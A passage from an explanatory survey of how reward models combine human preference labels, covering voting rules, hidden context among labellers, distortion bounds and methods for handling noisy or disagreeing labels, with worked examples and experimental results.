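Adding a third option, "about the same", can also help, because it would attract indifferent people but not people with firm opposite views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this kind of three-way feedback as a remedy when hidden groups make two-way labels ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies which mixtures of lasting differences and forced choices could explain the same labels. The range can be wide. If indifferent people choose at random when forced to pick, an 80–20 split for A could come from a population in which 20% prefer B, or from one in which 40% are indifferent and everyone else prefers A.

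Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also reveal more than asking them to compare pairs. Suppose A and A′ are nearly identical, and B is very different. If half the people firmly prefer B and the other half prefer the A style, all three pairs split 50–50, just as they would if everyone chose at random. When people choose from all three, those with firm preferences give B 50% and the other two 25% each, while people choosing at random give each response a third. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices identify almost everything about the distribution of preferences in one such model.

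Halpern and colleagues also describe work that uses response times to estimate how strongly people prefer one response. A quick answer suggests a clear preference, and a slow one suggests a close call. Response times are easy to record and could separate people who deliberate and then pick at random from people with firm views. But someone who clicks without reading is also quick, so response times can make a careless labeller look like a person with strong opinions.

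## What ranking results when labellers want different things?

Careful labellers who agree on the facts can still want different things, and the ranking then depends on the rule that combines their labels. Suppose an AI system can answer in three styles: a detailed answer (A), a short summary (B) or a single line (C). Fifty-five percent of the labellers value detail and rank the styles A, B, C from best to worst. The other 45% want a quick answer that still covers the main points, so they rank them B, C, A. Every labeller's choices match their own ranking, so none of the labels are mistakes.

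| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

A beats both B and C by majority, but B has the highest Borda score. If each pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry fit gives scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. It predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but B wins only 45% of those labels.

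B comes first because everyone ranks it first or second. The Borda score is the average number of points an option gets when each person gives 1 point to their first choice, half a point to their second and none to their last. A gets 1 point from 55% of people and none from the rest. B gets half a point from that 55% and 1 point from the other 45%.

If the developer drops C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A ranks first, even though no labeller has changed their mind about A or B.

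### Majority labels and single labellers

As noted earlier, fitting to the majority label on each pair gives the Copeland order, which here is A, B, C.

This works only if enough people label each comparison. Suppose the developer collects comparisons on thousands of prompts, takes a majority vote on each, and fits one score per style. With three labellers per comparison, the majority prefers A to B 57.5% of the time, barely more than 55%. B still has the higher Borda score, at 0.71 against 0.57. With odd-sized panels, A moves into first place only with at least 19 labellers per comparison.

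A finding by Xiao and colleagues seems to conflict with the Borda result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites their finding that training on human feedback follows majority rule if each comparison has a single labeller. In the example, majority rule would rank A first.

Both claims can be true if "majority" refers to the labels collected on a pair, not to the whole population. With one label on every pair, each observed win rate is 0 or 1. An item's share of wins then depends only on how many opponents it beats, so the Borda and Copeland orders are the same. But the single labels may not match what most people want. If a randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons only 0.55² ≈ 30% of the time, B wins both of its own 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the rest of the time.

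The Borda result instead concerns win rates across all labellers. A reward model can end up fitting those win rates even with one label per pair, because it learns to score similar responses alike. If each of a thousand prompts has one label comparing a detailed answer with a summary, about 550 of those labels will favour the detailed answer. The model combines them much as it would combine a thousand labels on one pair.

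An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that the training formula does follow the majority when applied to a single pair. Fitting only the A–B labels puts A ahead by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The order reverses only when the same scores must also fit the labels from comparisons with C.

### Hidden context and average satisfaction

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the model. In the example, the hidden context is the labeller's group. It can also be the criterion a labeller was told to use, the day of the week, or the momentary variation in Thurstone's model.

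A natural goal is to rank responses by how much people value them on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit gives this order if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, under a mild condition on its shape. Deviations caused by passing moods might meet these conditions, but those caused by a lasting taste for detail do not, because that taste raises a person's opinion of every detailed response at once.

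As the previous section explained, anonymous comparisons generally can't determine average utility. Here they can't even determine the ranking by average utility, because both sets of utilities in the table produce the same labels.

| | Utilities of A, B, C for the 55% | Utilities of A, B, C for the 45% | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people love A | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 5.5 | 1.45 |
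| Some people love B | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 1.1 | 5.05 |

Bradley-Terry puts B first in both cases. In the first, the majority and the average both favour A, so the fit can contradict them even when they agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a similar example. In the second case, the Borda order matches the average, but the majority doesn't.

The Borda and Copeland rules can both miss what matters most to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the only choice is whether to mention the grant, both rules leave it out, although the information matters far more to the students who need it. They also warn that a system that gives extra weight to strong feelings could end up serving the people with the most extreme views.

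### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is normal, and a neural network predicts its mean μ and standard deviation σ from the text. Win probabilities then follow Thurstone's formula for uncorrelated scores with unequal spreads. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

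The model can fit the 55/45 example almost perfectly. It gives A a slightly higher mean than B and C but a much wider spread, which marks A as the style people disagree about. Ranking by the mean puts A first, while ranking by a low percentile puts B first. But the fit would be the same for both rows of the utility table, so the fitted mean doesn't measure average utility.

To summarise how much hidden context matters in a dataset, the researchers calculate

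r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the σ²)

A value of 1 means that the responses themselves explain all the variation in scores. The test used Anthropic's data, where some labellers chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one.

| Training labels | r², normal version | r², ten-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
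| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave their lowest value when the criteria were mixed, although the models had no information that there were two criteria. The values are comparable only within a column, since 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other.

The test was also easier than a real search for hidden context. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed the criterion, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original labellers, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so its labels may have added noise as well as a second criterion. A low r² doesn't distinguish noise from a second criterion, because careless labels also widen the fitted spreads.

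The spread can still help a ranking avoid harmful responses. The researchers tested this on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both criteria scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. Ranking by the first percentile of the score distribution reduced this to 20.3% in the normal version and 13.4% in the ten-score version, while accuracy on the helpfulness labels fell by about two percentage points. Ranking by the mean did worse than the ordinary model, at 30.5% and 32.1%, so the improvement came from penalising responses with a wide spread. That penalty makes sense when labellers disagree about harm, but it would also lower the rank of a detailed answer that some readers find too long.

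### Is the Borda order a good compromise?

The main argument for Borda is that it favours responses most people find acceptable. In the example, nobody ranks B last, while 45% rank A last. A company that has to give everyone the same style might reasonably choose B. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that Borda can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

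*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which the summary with the lowest average utility has the highest Borda score. A third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for the medium one. If people choose according to Bradley-Terry, the medium summary wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons, but that is enough to rank it first.

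The study also used a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". It used the answers to estimate how much three political groups would value each option. The third option had the highest Borda score, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. These utilities depend on a model of how people choose, because nobody in the survey compared the options in pairs.

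More seriously, the Borda order depends on which responses the developer compares. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same mix, with A and B equally common. A ranks first if C makes up less than 10% of the mix, and B ranks first if C makes up more. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the mix determines the order.

C could even be a copy of B with a clumsy sentence added. Everyone would prefer B to the copy, and people who prefer A to B would prefer A to both, so each person's ranking would be the same as before. Adding the copy would then move B from second place to first. Language models easily produce many variants of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants may reflect how a developer sampled the responses more than what people want.

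Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response is weighted by how often it would be the nearest one to a point picked at random from the space of possible responses. Near-copies then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. The result depends on how the developer measures the distance between two texts. The guarantee also assumes that a small change to a response only slightly changes its win probabilities, so it would not cover a near-copy with one sentence that everybody dislikes.

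Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, people who want A to win could claim to prefer C to B. If a little over 35% of all labellers do this, or about two-thirds of A's supporters, B's Borda score falls below 0.55 and A comes first. These labellers would need to know which responses were competing and roughly how others were voting, which is more plausible on a public leaderboard than in a paid labelling job where people see one pair at a time.

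### Training for other voting rules

A developer who wants a different rule can only choose one that can be calculated from pairwise labels. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses Y, X, Z and the other half ranks them Z, X, Y. In a second population, half rank them X, Y, Z and half Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, yet X is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. Pairwise win rates therefore aren't enough to determine which response has the most first choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that Borda is the only rule awarding points by position that can be calculated from pairwise win rates alone. Copeland's rule, which doesn't award points by position, can also be calculated from them.

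An and colleagues change the rule by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Under Bradley-Terry, the penalty for a label that contradicts the scores keeps growing with the score gap, but under their "soft Kemeny" loss it levels off.

| Score gap in the wrong direction | Bradley-Terry penalty | Soft Kemeny penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

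As the curve becomes steeper, the total penalty approaches the number of contradicted labels, which Kemeny's rule minimises. In the example, with 100 labels per pair, the order A, B, C contradicts 90 labels and B, A, C contradicts 100, so Kemeny's rule puts A first.

An and colleagues prove that the best fit under their soft Kemeny loss approaches Kemeny's order, or the nearest order the reward model can represent. They prove less about their similar loss for Copeland's rule, only that it follows the majority on each pair considered separately. They tested both losses on simulated preferences among five to nine items, with a separate score for each item, and the soft Kemeny loss came much closer to Kemeny's order than Bradley-Terry did. The soft Kemeny loss may be harder to use in a large model, because a label that strongly contradicts the current scores barely changes them, so training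 could get stuck in a poor order.

### Keeping a cycle instead of forcing an order

When the majorities form a cycle, no rule can produce an order that agrees with all of them. Suppose instead that 40% of people rank the styles A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, 20% rank them C, A, B, and 10% rank them C, B, A. A beats B with 60% of the labels, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 60%. The Borda rule puts B first, although most people prefer A to B.

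A maximal lottery gives each response a probability instead of choosing a single winner. It sets the probabilities so that a response drawn from it does at least as well, on average, against one drawn from any other set of probabilities. With three responses in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 20 percentage points for A over B, 40 for B over C and 20 for C over A, so A gets 50%, and B and C get 25% each. Against a fixed choice of A, the lottery loses by 20 points when it draws B and wins by 20 points when it draws C.

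Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, applies this idea to training. It uses a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. Because the model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle. Training compares the AI system's responses with those of opponents based on its earlier versions, and favours the responses that win. The aim is a system that no other system would beat more than half the time. In practice, a penalty also keeps the system close to its starting point.

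A lottery does not produce a single ranking, so it suits a chatbot better than a list of the best essays. Two users who ask the same question may also get answers in different styles by chance.

A lottery can also make a style less likely because some people rank it higher. If half of the people with the ranking C, B, A move A above B, A's margin over B rises to 30 points. The new probabilities are 44% for A, 22% for B and 33% for C, so A is less likely than before. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against this as a property that Borda has and maximal lotteries lack.

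Randomness doesn't guarantee a minority a share, either. In the original 55/45 example, A beats every alternative, so the maximal lottery always chooses A and 45% of users always get their last choice. Kim and colleagues point out that when two responses are almost tied, both standard training and Nash learning put all the probability on the one slightly ahead, unless a penalty prevents this. A tiny shift in opinion can then reverse the outcome.

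They want each response's probability to reflect how many people rank it first. One way is to pick a person at random and use their favourite, which would give A 55% and B 45%. Those shares can't always be worked out from pairwise labels, as the X, Y and Z example shows, but the share of people who rank a response first can't exceed its lowest win rate against any rival. In the 55/45 example, those limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C. They add up to 100%, so each share must equal its limit. Kim and colleagues use the set of shares that are consistent with the labels to build a system that gives every group some weight and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

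### How much satisfaction can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far a method can fall short of the best average utility. Each person assigns each response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited labels. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half the best average utility.

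If each person labels one pair and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. For Borda, and so for Bradley-Terry fitting, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of D². They also prove that for large β, Borda's worst case is at least about β, twice the minimum.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper limit for Borda |
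|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens out, so a strong preference affects the labels less, relative to its size, than a weak one does. Suppose β = 5 and about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every pair splits 50–50. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the labels don't distinguish it from the rest.

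These are worst cases, so they don't predict the loss in a typical dataset. The 55/45 example corresponds to an extremely large β, because people in it never choose against their own ranking. The labels then carry no information about how strongly people feel, and always choosing A or always choosing B could each be arbitrarily far from the best average. Tossing a coin between A and B would guarantee at least half of the best average.

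Standard training can do much worse when it must keep the system close to its starting point. Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, X, Y and Z. All but one person in 5,000 value Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. The rest value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. If almost every comparison involves Z, Y wins slightly more often than X because those few people strongly prefer it. Now suppose the starting system almost never writes Z, and the penalty for moving away from the starting point prevents it from learning to. Training then favours Y over X, although X has 500 times the average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best system equally close to the starting point. The failure occurs only when the labelled responses are very different from those the system normally writes, so developers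 have a reason to keep the two similar.

Giving different users different responses can also reduce the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one system whose responses depend on which groups a user belongs to, such as those defined by the user's settings. The groups can overlap, and the method needs only one comparison per person. With enough labels, it guarantees every group a distortion of at most D, measured against the best single lottery for that group. Nash learning guarantees this only for the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the system is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

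The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using each person's ratings to simulate one comparison. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. In the 55/45 example, a system that knew who liked detail could give A to 55% of users and B to the rest, so everyone would get their first choice. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and when the system is in use. If the groups have nothing to do with people's tastes, the worst-case guarantee is no better than Nash learning's for the whole population.

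## What do noisy labels do to reward models and the systems trained on them?

Most of the models described so far give every item its own score. A reward model instead computes a score from the text of a prompt and a response, which changes the effect of label errors. Sun and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million votes on 130 AI models, so each model took part in about 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model training, by contrast, labellers usually see each response only once, so N responses have N/2 comparisons. If each response's score were fitted separately, a response that won its only comparison would get an infinite score, and one flipped label would reverse the pair's ranking.

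A network can do better because it uses the same internal weights for every response. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one response answers the question and the other evades it. Careful labellers would choose the answer 90% of the time, but 20% of the labels flip, so only about 74% of the recorded labels favour the answer. Chance typically moves that share by only 1.4 percentage points, so the network can learn that answering is better even though about 260 labels favour evasion. But a large network can also memorise the exact wording of each response and fit those 260 labels individually. It would then match its training labels perfectly and repeat some of their errors on new responses.

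A network can also score responses to different prompts on one scale, so labellers don't have to compare two responses to the same prompt. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, comparing across prompts improved the reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. However, the labels came from another reward model, and people may find it hard to judge whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice.

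### A reward model can overrule every labeller

Unanimity requires a reward model to score one response above another if every labeller prefers it. A Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response always meets this requirement when labellers are consistent and the design is balanced. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 theorem by Ge and co-authors, which proves that unanimity can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry and many other losses, even when the training data include every labeller's preference on every pair.

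For example, suppose a reward model scores responses by length and number of sources. All labellers prefer more sources when the lengths are equal. But they care more about length, and 80% prefer longer responses while 20% prefer shorter ones.

| How the first response differs | Labels | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer, same number of sources | 1,000 | 80% |
| 400 words longer, one more source | 1,000 | 80% |
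| Same length, one more source | 50 | 100% |

The best Bradley-Terry fit adds about 0.64 points for every 100 words and subtracts 0.95 for every source. It predicts that the response with the extra source wins only 28% of the comparisons in the last row, although it won all of them. Longer responses win 80% of the time whether they are 100 or 400 words longer, but this model must predict a larger majority for a larger difference. A negative weight on sources cancels much of the resulting overprediction in the second row, and the 50 unanimous labels in the last row are too few to outweigh that improvement in fit.

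None of these labels is an error. A model in which the effect of length levels off would give sources a positive weight here, but richer models can fail in other cases. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the theorem to richer classes of reward model. According to Dong and colleagues, the same work offers a remedy, which is to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that the fit respects unanimity and pairwise majorities.

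Dong and colleagues also point to a different drawback of richer models. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as identical, and it shrinks as the model distinguishes more features. The other comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as cycles, and it tends to grow as the model separates responses it previously treated as identical. In tests on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. This result probably reflects how the researchers fitted the scores, because with unlimited labels and a perfect fit, a richer model can reproduce any scores a simpler one could give, so its lowest possible loss can't be higher.

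### How training magnifies small errors

As described earlier, training balances high scores against staying close to the starting point, called the base policy. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution. For a given prompt, the trained system writes response y with a probability proportional to

π_base(y) × exp(β r(y))

where π_base(y) is the base policy's probability, r(y) is the score, and β is the strength of the optimisation. (In the previous section, β stood for the reliability of people's choices.) A larger β means a weaker penalty for leaving the base policy. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(β × score gap), and an error of δ in the gap multiplies them by exp(βδ).

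Suppose two responses are equally good and the base policy produces them equally often, but label errors raise one's reward 0.2 points above the other's. This is a small error under the Bradley-Terry model, equivalent to a 55–45 split of the labels.

| β | How often the trained system picks the overrated response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 20 | 98% |

Random flips shrink large reward gaps by a bigger proportion than small ones, so changing β can't fully undo this. If label errors halved every gap, doubling β would restore the same policy.

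DPO trains without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = (1/β) ln[π(y)/π_base(y)] plus a constant, where π is the trained policy. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly, so flipped labels affect it in much the same way as they affect a reward model.

Developers can also leave the system unchanged, generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. This also favours responses whose scores are too high. If quality and scoring error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best-scoring of 500 responses is on average about 2.1 standard deviations better in quality than a typical response, compared with 3.0 if the scores were perfect.

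### Does only the order of the scores matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Two reward models that rank 500 responses in the same order will select the same best response, even if their scores differ, so Bradley-Terry is one option among several.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that treats every response that won its comparison as a positive example and every response that lost as a negative one, ignoring the opponent. The log-odds it assigns to winning serve as the score. The researchers tested this on prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using six base models and 40,000 simulated labels for each reward model, with 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less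 as errors became more common.

In this experiment, the chance of a correct label followed a logistic curve in the score gap, so Bradley-Terry was the right noise model throughout. The classifiers' advantage at high error rates must have had another cause, perhaps that they were easier to fit. The simulated errors also fell mostly on close pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about careless clicks on obvious ones.

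The theoretical guarantee is hard to use with human labels. It applies only if the reward model's order matches more than 85% of the labels, but if labellers err 17% of the time, even a perfect order can match only about 83%. The argument also assumes that there is one true order, which people with different values don't share, and that labellers get it right more often as the gap between two responses widens.

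The size of the gaps between scores also matters in training with a penalty. Suppose the base policy writes three responses equally often and β is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the trained system writes the best response 67% of the time. Changing the scores to 0, 1 and 4 keeps the same order but raises this to 94%, so the answers are much less varied. An order-only objective is therefore better suited to picking the best of several samples than to this kind of training.

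### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

When w beats l, the Bradley-Terry loss is L(w,l) = −ln σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ is the logistic curve. Suppose each label has a known probability e of being flipped. One common adjustment, label smoothing, treats every label as partly wrong:

(1 − e) L(w,l) + e L(l,w)

The other starts from a requirement. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss L* should equal the ordinary loss on the unflipped label, whichever response that label favours:

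(1 − e) L*(w,l) + e L*(l,w) = L(w,l)

(1 − e) L*(l,w) + e L*(w,l) = L(l,w)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e, the second by e, and subtracting removes L*(l,w). The result is the unbiased loss:

L*(w,l) = [(1 − e) L(w,l) − e L(l,w)] / (1 − 2e)

Corrections of this kind for DPO date from before 2025, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) is a well-known example.

Suppose response A is 2 points ahead of B, a careful labeller would choose A, and 10% of labels flip.

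| Loss | If the label says A | If the label says B | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.327 |
| Smoothed | 0.327 | 1.927 | 0.487 |
| Unbiased | −0.123 | 2.377 | 0.127 |

The unbiased loss averages 0.127, the same as the ordinary loss on a clean label. Smoothing applies the flips a second time rather than removing their effect. If careful labellers would choose A 80% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels lowers A's recorded share to 74%. With many labels, the ordinary loss fits 74%, the smoothed loss 69% and the unbiased loss 80%.

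Smoothing helps instead by limiting overconfidence. If a network can memorise a pair's only label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, whereas the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The unbiased loss makes memorising worse, because it falls without limit as the gap grows. It therefore needs another restraint, such as a penalty on large scores or a short training run.

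The unbiased loss also requires the correct flip rate, e. It converts a recorded share of 74% into (0.74 − e)/(1 − 2e). If the developer assumes 20% flips instead of the true 10%, the fitted win rate is 90% instead of 80%. Assuming 30% gives an impossible 110%, so the score gap grows without limit.

Correcting every pair for the same average flip rate can also distort the scores when labels flip more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose careful labellers would choose the better response 80% of the time on each of two pairs, but 20% of the second pair's labels are flipped and none of the first pair's are. The recorded shares are then 80% for the first pair and 68% for the second. Correcting both for the average flip rate of 10% gives 87.5% and 72.5%, which makes the score gap between responses about twice as large in the first pair as in the second, although the two gaps should be equal.

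### Experiments with added flips

Researchers usually test robustness by deliberately flipping some of the training labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) does this with Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. It compares DPO with Dr. DPO, a 2024 version designed for noisy labels, and with the paper's own method, GAPO. GAPO slightly shifts the model's weights in the direction that most reduces the average score gap in a batch of pairs, then reduces the influence of the pairs whose gaps shrink most. The table shows how often each trained model preferred the right response on test pairs.

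| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
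| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, as one would expect if the network averages errors over many pairs. GAPO was the most accurate at every rate of random flips, including zero. As the rate rose from 0% to 40%, GAPO lost 7.0 points and DPO lost 6.3, so GAPO's lead is not clear evidence that it is more robust.

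Flips that depended on length were much more harmful. Cho and colleagues chose these flips to make shorter responses look better, which gave the network a consistent false pattern to learn. At a 20% flip rate, Dr. DPO fell below 50%, worse than guessing. GAPO did better but only tied with DPO at a 40% flip rate. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since DPO scored higher at a 20% flip rate than at 10%.

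Cho and colleagues also checked whether GAPO gives flipped labels less weight. In a run with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. GAPO tended to discount flipped labels, but about 70% of the labels it discounted most had not been flipped.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM, a filter based on optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. SelectiveRM matches labels to the reward model's predictions, and the distance is larger when the texts are less alike or when the label and the prediction differ more. It matches only a fixed share of the data and ignores the labels that are too far away to match. The best share to keep was roughly one minus the flip rate, so this method also needs an estimate of the noise.

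In the tests, the researchers turned ratings of single responses into yes-or-no labels, then flipped some of the labels. The table gives the mean squared error on unflipped test data, so lower is better.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| F-correction, which adjusts the loss for estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
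| ILDE, the best earlier method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM clearly beat training without a correction, but its lead over ILDE was small. AI systems trained with the reward models also improved. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745, as rated by an AI judge.

### Do these results apply to real disagreement?

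Researchers who test a method by adding flips design the errors themselves and treat the original labels as correct. With real labels, nobody knows which ones are wrong, and if each person gives only one anonymous label, nobody can tell random errors from a real minority view (see the section on individual labellers). If 70% of people prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones, the unbiased loss with e = 0.3 would turn the 70% majority into 100%. A filter set to discard 30% of the labels would tend to remove those from people who prefer brief answers.

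A method that succeeds with added flips can therefore cope with the kind of error the researchers added. That success doesn't show that it handles differences in values well. It also doesn't show that the method handles other kinds of error, since Dr. DPO beat DPO under random flips but lost to it under most of the length-dependent ones. The test labels can also share the biases of the training labels, and a reward model then scores well by copying those biases.

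Smoothing looks less promising in a comparison that used labels as collected. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with and without label smoothing on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from a large preference collection. The table shows the change in accuracy with smoothing, in percentage points. The first results column covers held-out pairs from the same collection, and the others cover separate benchmarks.

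| Base model and pairs | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | −0.3 | −1.5 | +2.8 | −3.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | −0.6 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | +0.2 | −2.7 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +1.7 |

Smoothing made almost no difference on the same collection and had mixed effects elsewhere. This is consistent with how smoothing works, since it shrinks the gap between the two responses in a pair without changing which one ranks higher.

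Duan and colleagues had more success with a method that describes each response by a small number of active, non-negative factors. With 40,000 pairs and Gemma 2B, it raised accuracy on the same collection from 68.8% to 74.2% without any added flips. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the labels, it did about as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry with 10% to 20% corrupted. The gain without added flips suggests that the method learns better features in general as well as resisting flips.

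### Using the strength of a preference

Some labellers say how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to use these answers. One of them, the soft-label method, turns each level of preference into a probability. It has the same form as label smoothing, but with a separate e for each level.

| Label | Probability | Equivalent e | Score gap with the lowest loss |
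|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| Better | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

This makes some sense as a way to handle error, because people in the small retest described earlier repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. But the probabilities are arbitrary, and a labeller who slightly prefers a response may be quite certain of that preference. Other methods require a larger score gap for stronger preferences or multiply the loss by the strength. Both give strong labels more influence, so a strong label does more harm when it is wrong.

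Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between levels from the data. Their model takes "slightly better" to mean that the score gap lies within a certain range, so training penalises gaps that are too large as well as gaps that are too small. They report that its predictions were within one level of the label about 85% of the time. This is a lenient measure, since a prediction one level off can turn a slight preference into a tie.

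### Soft labels, majority labels and dropped pairs

When several people label each pair, a developer can train on the share of votes (a soft label), on the majority choice, or only on the pairs where everyone agreed. A soft label gives the same average loss as training on each person's label separately, so it preserves the population's win rate. The other two methods exaggerate it. Suppose three people label each pair, and each prefers the better-liked response with probability P. The majority then prefers that response with probability P²(3 − 2P). Among unanimous pairs, the probability is P³ / (P³ + (1 − P)³), which makes the score gap exactly three times as large.

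| | P = 60% | P = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 60% | 80% |
| Majority labels | 65% | 90% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 77% | 98% |
| Share of pairs that are unanimous | 28% | 52% |

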